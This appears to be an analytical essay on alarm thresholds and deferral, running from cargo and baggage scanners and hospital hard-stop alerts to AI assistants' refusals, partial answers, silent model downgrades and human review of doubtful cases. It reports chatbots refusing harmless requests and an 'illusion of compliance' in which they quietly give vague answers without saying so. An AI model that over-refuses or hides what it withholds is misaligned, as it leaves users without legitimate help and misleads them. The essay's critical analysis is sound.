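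The strict alarm was right 69% of the time when 30 in every 100 containers were faulty. If only one in 100 were faulty, about 5% of its alarms would be right. To reach 69% again, the designer would have to raise the threshold until the alarm missed about 98% of the faults. A much better machine, with the d′ of 3.3 from the airport example, could reach 69% while missing about 28% of the threats. These are textbook calculations that assume bell curves, not predictions for a real scanner. But they suggest that raising the threshold solves the problem of false alarms only when the threat is fairly common or the machine is very good.

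The student-pilot study and the Berlin study both favoured an alarm that was right about 70% of the time, although their results seem to contradict each other. They differ mostly in whether they call such an alarm lenient or strict. Wickens and Colcombe, who tested the student pilots, concluded that alerts that miss many conflicts are harmful and that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms. But their lenient alert was right 72% of the time, because more than half of the encounters were real conflicts, which made it slightly more trustworthy than the "strict" alarm in Berlin.

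Zirk and colleagues do not recommend strict alarms for general use. They think it "highly doubtful" that developers will build a system that misses more faults when others could hold them responsible for those misses. With the strict alarm, 7 faults get through, and the machine missed all of them. With the lenient one, about 14 get through, but the machine missed only one and an operator ignored the alarms for the rest. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to prefer the lenient alarm, even though it lets twice as many faults through.

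They see an exception in medicine, where a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a monitor with a higher threshold may sound later rather than miss the event. Elsewhere they recommend four levels as a compromise, because designers can keep the low threshold and most users will ignore the lowest warnings anyway. This is a slightly strange reason to add a warning, since it reduces the misses counted against the designer but relies on a signal that the designer expects people to ignore.

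### Subway bags

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared plain and graded alerts when people did have their own evidence. Graduate students at Tsinghua University had nine seconds to judge each baggage X-ray, with advice from a simulated detector. A knife, a gun, scissors or a cutter appeared in 30% of the images. The binary form of the detector showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded form could also show "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less confident. A third form, automatic clearing, worked like the binary one but hid every image it judged safe, so students rechecked only the flagged ones.

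Each student used each of the three forms for 100 images, with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The detector's own d′ at those levels was 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56.

With the binary alert, students did better than the detector alone at every reliability level, by about 70%, 41% and 11%. With the graded alert, they did best at 80% reliability and worst at 90%, where their average d′ was 1.87. They would have scored much better by always following the detector's advice. The difference between the binary and graded alerts was statistically significant only at 90%. Zhou concludes that graded alerts suit less reliable machines and binary alerts suit more reliable ones, whose users can mostly just follow the advice.

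This result is striking, but the figure of 1.87 is an average over only six people. Zhou analysed data from 18 students, six at each level of reliability. Zhou reports recruiting 21 and excluding one because his accuracy fell below the detector's, but doesn't account for the other two. The exclusion is awkward because the average student using the graded alert at 90% was also less accurate than the detector.

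Zhou's explanation, that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion, can't fully account for the gap. At 90% reliability, only 16 images in 100 got a "Warning" or a "Possible safe". If the students had followed every confident message and tossed a coin for those 16, their d′ would still have been about 2.4. To average 1.87, they must have gone against many confident messages as well. Perhaps seeing ambiguous messages made them trust the confident ones less, which would be an important drawback of grading if a larger study confirmed it. With six people, chance could also have produced much of the gap.

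Zhou left automatic clearing out of the d′ comparison because someone who never sees the cleared images is doing a different task. The 70% detector wrongly cleared 9 of every 30 forbidden items and the 90% detector wrongly cleared 3, and the students had no chance to catch them. Students in the 70% group told Zhou that they found this unacceptable. In the 90% group, automatic clearing got the highest average ratings on all five measures of trust, though the three forms differed significantly only in perceived reliability. These ratings are weak evidence that automatic clearing is safe, because the students never saw the images it wrongly cleared.

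### When the gate can refuse

Even a strict alarm leaves the decision to a person, but many gates do not. Hospital prescribing software can block an order outright, which removes the problem of ignored warnings but makes false alarms far more serious. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the user from taking an action or requires a third party to override it, and describes such alerts as increasingly common and sometimes problematic.

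The best-known test of a plain pass-or-block decision is a randomised trial that Brian Strom and his colleagues began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006 and published in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. The trial targeted orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Pharmacists at the university hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians still prescribed them together.

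The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all of them resident doctors, either to continue with the phone calls or to get a new alert that blocked the order. Its message was that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The alert was a "nearly" hard stop, which Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes as a block that clinicians can lift only by a deliberately inconvenient method. They could phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

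The block changed what clinicians did. They didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the comparison group when the alert would have appeared. The ten-minute limit may overstate the block's effect, since a pharmacist's call could easily come later than a message on the screen. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

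The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because of four patients in the group with the block. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers checked the records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to stop. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the alert would work that it didn't want to deny it to the comparison group.

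The alerts in that group concerned only 52 patients, so four is about 8%. It remains unknown whether the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar point out that finding out would require counting the bleeds in the records of patients who did receive both drugs. This gap is common in the field. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts and found that 58 reported better prescribing, but fewer than one in six reported what happened to patients. Most of the studies also fell short of the review's quality criteria.

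The software in Philadelphia could reliably detect that a clinician had ordered both drugs, but not whether the patient needed both anyway. The clinician could often judge that. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at its hospitals still received both drugs when the trial was published, sometimes with good reason, as with some HIV patients. Blocking the order works badly in such cases because it gives too little weight to what the clinician knows, just as the strict alarm gave too little weight to what the operator could see by glancing at the container. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

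In hospitals that keep their hard stops, busy staff also find ways around them. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a medication safety bulletin, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in deciding which orders to block, so that they have less reason to evade the block later. This departs from the original argument, in which the designer alone decides what to block because the designer knows best.

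## The case for letting a limited answer through

The prescribing software in Philadelphia could only accept an order or block it, so patients who needed the blocked antibiotic waited or went without. An AI assistant can also give part of an answer. Someone who asks how thieves steal cars may be a thief, a novelist or a worried owner. An assistant that only outlines the common methods gives the novelist and the owner most of what they wanted while giving a thief little.

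A qualified pass lets a limited answer through. Some developers run a classifier, a separate AI system that checks each request for risk, and others train the assistant to recognise risky requests itself. The assistant can then give general information without any detail that someone could act on, or answer the safe part of the question and state what it is leaving out. The developer can also send the request to a weaker model, which answers as well as it can. A warning label on a social media post or a "probably" in an AI answer also qualifies the content, but without removing any of it.

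### What a third option is worth

If helping a malicious user is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a pass-or-block gate should again refuse any request with more than a 9% chance of being malicious. Suppose a limited answer does a harmless user only a fifth as much harm as a refusal, and gives a malicious user a tenth of the help that a full answer would. The table shows the average harm from each response, counting the harm of refusing one harmless request as 1.

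| Chance that the request is malicious | Full answer | Limited answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 9% | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 6.00 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The limited answer has the lowest expected loss from about 2% to about 44%. Its advantage is largest near the old 9% cut-off, where passing and blocking are almost equally bad. But a designer who has this option should start using it at 2%, so many more harmless requests will get a reduced response.

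The result depends on the two figures I assumed, a fifth and a tenth. Researchers have some evidence on how much a limited answer bothers an innocent user and how much it still helps a malicious one, though less than their headline results suggest.

### How people rate a partial answer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot responses. The questions looked harmless on their own, such as a request for classic jokes. The researchers gave each question either an innocent motive (compiling a coffee-table book) or a malicious one (using the jokes to offend a particular group). Each participant tried four mock chatbots and saw one question with each type of motive on every chatbot. The chatbot answered one question fully and gave some kind of refusal to the other.

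| Style | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly and gives no reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague or general information and doesn't mention that it is holding anything back |
| Full compliance | Answers completely |

After each of the 3,840 responses, participants used seven-point scales to rate how far the chatbot had complied and how appropriate, helpful and transparent it was. They also rated, among other things, how frustrated they felt and whether they would use it again.

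Of the four kinds of refusal, direct refusals lowered positive ratings the most. Partial compliance lowered them the least, by less than half as much, and explained refusals and redirections fell in between. A limited answer therefore seems to annoy people much less than a direct refusal.

However, annoyance is a poor guide to how much an assistant should withhold. Participants liked full answers best even when playing someone malicious, and the motive hardly affected ratings overall.

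The definition of partial compliance is also a problem for anyone who wants to copy the approach. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and they write that it creates an "illusion of compliance". Participants rated it higher than the direct refusal on transparency, among other measures, even though the direct refusal was openly a refusal, so their ratings measure how open an answer seemed rather than how open it was.

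The study did not test whether participants knew what was missing. The question about how far the chatbot had complied comes close, but a person can sense that an answer is vague without knowing which facts it lacks. The study also did not measure how much harm the limited answers prevented, and could hardly have done so, since the questions were neutral and the researchers had screened every response for harmful content.

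Each exchange also ended after one response, which GPT-4o had written beforehand. A real user can keep asking for more detail, and a third evasive answer may well irritate them more than an immediate refusal would.

Redirection is the closest the study comes to an honest limited answer, because the chatbot declines openly and then offers something useful. It scored below partial compliance. People may have disliked the open refusal or getting information on a different topic. Redirection differed from partial compliance in both ways, so the study can't show whether a partial answer that admitted its limits would have scored just as well.

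Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models used partial compliance less often than the other refusal styles. Six reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training, often ranked it last. The researchers think these rankings partly explain why assistants seldom use it.

### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed what it rewards when training its GPT-5 models. Under the older method, refusal training, a model learned to fully answer requests it classed as safe and refuse those it classed as unsafe. The classification depended heavily on wording. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

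The new method looks at the answer instead of the request. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer for harmless requests, high-level guidance for restricted ones, and a polite refusal with alternatives where even a partial answer would be unsafe. It then has the model practise on many requests and scores each response with

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious breach of the safety policy gets an s of 0, and a minor breach gets a score between 0 and 1. A response can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting a useful alternative.

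Suppose, with made-up scores, that the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s). A complete but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) earns 0, a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) earns 0.1, and a safe overview (h = 0.6, s = 1) earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the overview. If OpenAI had added the two scores instead, the dangerous answer would have earned 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

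Multiplying the scores doesn't make safety an absolute limit, though. An answer with a minor breach (h = 0.9, s = 0.8) would score 0.72, which is higher than the safe overview's score. How strictly the model stays within the policy therefore depends on how much the grader lowers s for small breaches.

OpenAI also rewrote the policy. The test for requests about wrongdoing used to be whether the user wanted advice or instructions, but it is now whether the response would make the harmful act materially easier. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but if a user says they intend to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

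To test the method, the researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and had another AI model grade the responses. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training, and two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses) and by 10 on malicious ones. In the smaller model, the new method improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity.

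The controlled pair is the better evidence for the method. Its largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious requests. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety advice 2. A model can therefore gain a full point by adding safety advice to its refusals. On harmless and dual-use requests, where a partial answer should help most, the gains were significant but small.

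Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at how much help a malicious user still gets. They had an AI grader rate the likely harm of the unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risks. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This fits the idea that a model trained to answer in general terms gives away less detail when it fails. But these figures are the grader's estimates. It judged each response separately, and nobody tested what a patient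 person could assemble from a dozen partial answers.

In the paper's main example, GPT-5 tells the user which details it won't provide and then offers other help, which is about as clear as a limited answer can be. The reward encourages this clarity only indirectly, by counting a transparent refusal as helpful. It has no separate score for admitting an omission, and neither the AI grader nor the human reviewers had to judge whether a reader could tell that something was missing.

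### Fable 5 and the reduction nobody would see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it used a weaker model to give limited answers to some requests. Anthropic explained in its launch post that classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a copy of it. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any request they flagged, and the user would be told every time. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

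Fable 5 handled requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems for training a large model, differently from the other categories. According to the original system card (the technical document released with the model), reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, it would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal signals as it ran, or apply a small amount of extra training. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

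The company had disclosed the policy in its system card, but users would not learn whether it had affected the answer they received.

According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Many people objected especially to the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the announcement "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, found it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried about the effect on academic research.

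Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. With an invisible safeguard, Anthropic said, it could target requests more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised that these requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 like the others.

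Innocent users need to know when a safeguard has weakened an answer. The argument for secrecy has some merit, because attackers would also learn from a notice at once that they had triggered the safeguard, and could rephrase the request and try again. But suppose a graduate student asks for help with training code and gets a poor answer. The question may be too hard for the model, the student may have explained it badly, or a safeguard may have weakened the answer. If the student can't tell which, they may spend a week building on bad code, when a refusal would have led them to look elsewhere within a minute.

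This undermines the calculation in the table, which assumed that a limited answer is a fifth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. If silently weakening the answer is worse for that user than refusing, then refusing is always better than giving the weakened answer, however likely the request is to be malicious.

Silence also affects people whose requests never trigger the safeguard. Once they know that some answers are secretly worse, they have reason to suspect any disappointing answer on a related topic. Users also can't report false alarms they can't see, so they had no way to check Anthropic's claim that there would be very few.

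### The price in false alarms

The visible switches included many false alarms, as Anthropic expected. Anthropic reported at launch that switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken switches.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the model returned from a suspension under US export controls, explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch because the company wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. A new cybersecurity classifier, added before the model returned, increased the number of harmless requests flagged during ordinary coding and debugging.

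Biology had the broadest filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests.

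That number gives a rough idea of how often the first classifier was wrong. If the new one flags only requests that the old one would also have flagged, about 85 of every 100 original switches involved requests that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer. By the company's later standard, the first classifier's PPV would be at most about 15%, close to the airport scanner's 16%. Some of the remaining 15 switches will also be false alarms, because the new classifier has a safety margin too.

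A threshold this low would be hard to defend if every flag meant a refusal, but it is easier to defend when the user still gets an answer from a capable model, as the table suggests. How much users lose from a switch varies a lot, though. Someone who wants a blood test explained probably loses little with an Opus model. A drug researcher may lose the reason for using Fable 5, and Anthropic concedes that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

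### What the notice tells the user

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how model switching works for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but doesn't cover the newer Fable 5.2. When a classifier flags a request, the app sends it to an Opus model, shows a notice about the switch and labels the answer with that model's name. Biology and chemistry requests go to the newer Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking techniques still go to Opus 4.8. The conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back.

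Users who don't want a weaker answer can turn off automatic switching to a less capable model. A flagged request is then blocked instead of getting a limited answer. The conversation pauses, and the user can reword the request or send it to the less capable model themselves. For developers who connect their own software to the model, blocking is the default, and the system returns a reason for the block.

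The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so something the user never typed can trigger a switch. Without a notice, users would find it almost impossible to work out that this had happened. Users can report mistaken blocks, and the company uses the reports to narrow its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* extends the same approach to Opus 5 and 5.5 and promises that "all fallbacks are transparent". The exception is attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which both models block instead of passing to a weaker model.

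Both articles list frontier model development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic had first kept its safeguard in this category secret, partly to keep false alarms rare. The articles give no figures. The classifiers had also had three months of improvement by then, so the company may have been right that a good visible safeguard takes time. But it evidently didn't need permanent secrecy to make the safeguard fairly precise.

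A label with a model's name is still a crude disclosure. Users can learn from it that a stronger model might have done better, but not what that model would have added or whether it would have disagreed. GPT-5's statement that it has left out particular technical details is more useful in this respect because readers know what to look for elsewhere, though malicious readers learn this too.

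## The case for sending only doubtful cases to a person

A gate can also pass or block items automatically when its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this selective prediction or learning to defer. Its supporters argue that people and machines make different mistakes, so a person is most likely to improve on the machine where the machine is close to guessing. Reviewers' time is also expensive, and this design uses none of it on the thousands of items the machine would get right anyway.

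### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100, a review costs 5, and reviewers err on 10% of hard cases. The average cost of a review, including the reviewers' mistakes, is

5 + 0.10 × 100 = 15

If the machine decides alone, the average cost is its chance of error times 100. The gate should therefore defer whenever that chance exceeds 15%. More generally, with C for the cost of a wrong decision, R for the cost of a review and h for the reviewers' error rate, it should defer when

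chance of machine error > h + R / C

A gate that estimates the chance that an item is harmful needs two thresholds if it is to send only doubtful cases to a reviewer. For example, it could pass items below 15%, block items above 85% and send the rest to the reviewer.

This band moves if one kind of error is worse than the other. If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 10, the gate should pass items below about 7%, block those above about 21% and send the rest to a person. With the same costs, a gate that can only pass or block has a cut-off of 9%, which falls between those two limits.

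The table applies the original rule to 1,000 cases. It assumes that reviewers err on 10% of all of them.

| Cases | Machine's chance of error | Cost if the machine decides | Cost if a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1% | 700 | 10,500 |
| 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 40% | 4,000 | 1,500 |

The machine alone would cost 6,700 and reviewers alone 15,000. Sending only the last 100 cases to reviewers would cost 4,200. Reviewers would probably err on fewer than 10% of the easy cases, but even if they made no mistakes on the first 700, their time would cost 3,500, five times as much as the machine's errors on those cases.

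### When the confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the machine's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose the machine reports 90% confidence in the middle group but is right only 75% of the time. It decides those 200 cases itself, and its mistakes cost 5,000. Sending the cases to reviewers would have cost 3,000. If the machine is instead underconfident and reports 80% on the 700 easy cases, it sends them all to reviewers, who then have 800 cases to read instead of 100. The easy cases cost 10,500 instead of 700.

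Overconfidence is harder to notice than underconfidence. Reviewers complain when their queue is eight times too long, but nobody looks at the cases the machine decided when it should have sent them to a reviewer. A designer can find these errors only by having people check a random sample of the cases the machine has decided.

A system that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two tests of Google's mammography software. The first used 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, and the second used 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where the software had no influence on care. The software did well on the past mammograms, but the new cases differed enough that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold.

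### Should the reviewer see the machine's guess?

When a case reaches a reviewer, the machine has usually produced a prediction about it, though not a very good one. The designer has to decide whether to show the reviewer that prediction and whether to tell them that the machine deferred the case.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both choices with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. These cameras take huge numbers of pictures, and about seven in ten show no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI model filtered out the empty ones and deferred about 1% of the pictures to a person. The researchers estimated that this would reduce a month's human work from about 302 hours to at most 3.

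They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred pictures, 20 with each of four messages. The messages gave the model's prediction, the fact that it had deferred, both, or neither. Participants had to say whether each picture contained an animal.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% correct | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% correct | about 59% |

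People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but didn't know its guess. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder after learning of a deferral because they expected a difficult picture, but they didn't record how long people looked.

The predictions did harm because wrong ones influenced people more than right ones did. Compared with showing nothing, showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it got wrong. Even without seeing the predictions, people tended to agree with the model when it was right, so correct predictions could improve accuracy less than wrong ones could reduce it.

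The researchers chose the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half, which made its predictions no better than chance. In their full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of deferred pictures. If people were swayed to the same extent there, seeing the prediction would lower their accuracy by less than one point on average, and it would start to help once the model was right on about 63%. The experiment therefore gives a good reason to hide predictions that are little better than chance, but not to hide all predictions.

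Telling reviewers that the machine deferred may also help less in practice. Participants saw that message on only half of their pictures, so they could use it to pick out the ones that deserved extra care. In a working system, the reviewer's queue contains only deferred cases, so the message would soon become routine. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. Two experts on the Serengeti pictures also did better when they knew about the deferral, but their results differed in other ways.

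### Evidence without a verdict

An AI system can give a reviewer more than its guess at the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of help works best for checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The study was part of Google DeepMind's research on amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI.

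The researchers' AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the confidence. This simple measure was fairly well calibrated.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual human raters averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among them reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

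The gain also required five or six ratings per sentence. In a later round, one unassisted rater was right on about 69% of these sentences. With the costs from the earlier example, using one such rater would cost about 36 per sentence, slightly less than the AI's 40. A panel of five or six would cost about 56, so the case should then stay with the AI.

Next, the researchers ran ten versions of the rating task with separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. Only showing the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict significantly improved accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. Raters who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help.

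Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence were correct 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, which is what Jain and colleagues mean by over-reliance. Raters who saw only the evidence were correct 79% of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than people without help when it was wrong.

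Displaying the AI's confidence didn't prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence level, which was low for all of these sentences, still did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Raters who saw the verdict without the confidence level showed no statistically significant over-reliance, though the difference between the two groups may be chance. These results give designers little reason to expect that a "low confidence" label will make reviewers suitably sceptical.

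In a further round, the researchers combined evidence with majority voting and reached 91.3% accuracy overall. All earlier participants could join this round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. By the last round, the raters had become much better at the task, and evidence no longer helped them significantly. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

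### The best policy for fact-checking

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best design by measuring how accurate people are when they see each level of AI confidence. They then used the results to calculate which cases to defer and what to show the reviewers.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. They could search the web, and they saw the AI model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had corrected these estimates by sorting the model's raw scores into 200 groups and replacing each score with the actual share of true statements in its group.

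When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have got by following the AI. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also worked less on cases where the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time when the probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

In the second stage, about 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

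| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, always | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People, always | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, always | One of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| People, in doubtful cases only | Only the share of true statements among those cases | 74.7% |
| People, in doubtful cases only | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

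For comparison, GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3%. The policy in the last row was the best, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted. Under this policy, the machine decides when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the rest with the probability shown to them. It also reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. However, showing the probability in the doubtful cases made no significant difference; a probability near 50% gives a reviewer very little information.

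It did no harm either, unlike the predictions in the Serengeti experiment and the verdicts at Google DeepMind. One explanation is that a bare "57% likely to be true" sounds like doubt, whereas "no animal present" sounds like a decision. The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after every statement, so they could learn how reliable the AI's numbers were, which reviewers at work often can't do.

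The policy maximises accuracy without counting the cost of human time. It sent about 45% of statements to people and raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, preventing three or four errors per 100 reviews. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, 100 reviews would cost 500 and save about 350. At those costs, reviewing a narrower band would be worthwhile, because people would prevent about 12 errors per 100 reviews of statements near 50%.

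In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the effect of using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that could search the web. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of those statements lie near the edge of the band, where people are barely better than the machine. The estimate uses the 2024 human results and assumes people would respond the same way to the new model's probabilities.

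*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found a gain of just 0.4 points from combining human and AI judgements, because the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items. Even a perfect deferral rule could improve results only on those items.

### Mammograms in three groups

The German breast-screening programme has used a related design on a very large scale. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram independently. If either is suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

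Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied the addition of AI software from the company Vara, some of whose staff were among the researchers. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software sorts the scans into three groups:

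- It tags the least suspicious scans, nearly 60% of the total, as normal.
- It leaves those in the middle unmarked, and radiologists read them without any AI advice.
- It keeps an alert ready for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist reads the scan first, and the alert appears only if the radiologist calls it normal. It marks the suspicious area and asks for a second look.

In the middle group, the software hides its guess from the reviewer, as the results of the Serengeti experiment suggest it should. Because the alert comes late, radiologists also form their own opinion before they see the machine's assessment.

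Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of those cases. These changes led to 541 recalls and the diagnosis of 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed.

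The study was not randomised, which caused a serious problem. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software for each scan, and they could see the normal tags before choosing. Some used it to get through the normal scans quickly, then switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the scan. Without the adjustment, the figures are 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, and 44.5 and 38.4 recalls, so the finding that recalls didn't increase depends on the adjustment. Several other ways of adjusting gave similar results, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

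In PRAIM, radiologists still read the scans tagged normal, so it isn't full deferral either. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read those scans, the reading workload would have fallen by 57%, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. As with automatic bag clearing, the outcome depends on how many dangerous cases the machine clears. Radiologists using the software found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans it had tagged normal.

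That count leaves out any cancers the radiologists missed. They may have looked less carefully at these scans, on which they spent a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 on unmarked ones. Radiologists using their old software found 25 cancers among 107,164 normal-tagged scans, almost twice the rate in that count. With so few cancers and no randomisation, this is only a hint that the tag contributed to missed cancers, but the follow-up over two to three years should show how many.

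### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Deferral gives reviewers harder cases, so the decision rule uses their error rate on those cases. A designer who measures it on ordinary cases will defer far too often. Individual volunteers in the Serengeti project were right on about 96% of ordinary pictures, while participants in the experiment were right on only 58% of the deferred ones when they had no message. The expected loss from a review is 9 with the first figure and 47 with the second, and at 47 the machine should decide almost every case itself. The real gap in accuracy is uncertain because the two groups were different people and the deferred pictures were a specially balanced set, but it would have to be much smaller before a designer could safely ignore it.

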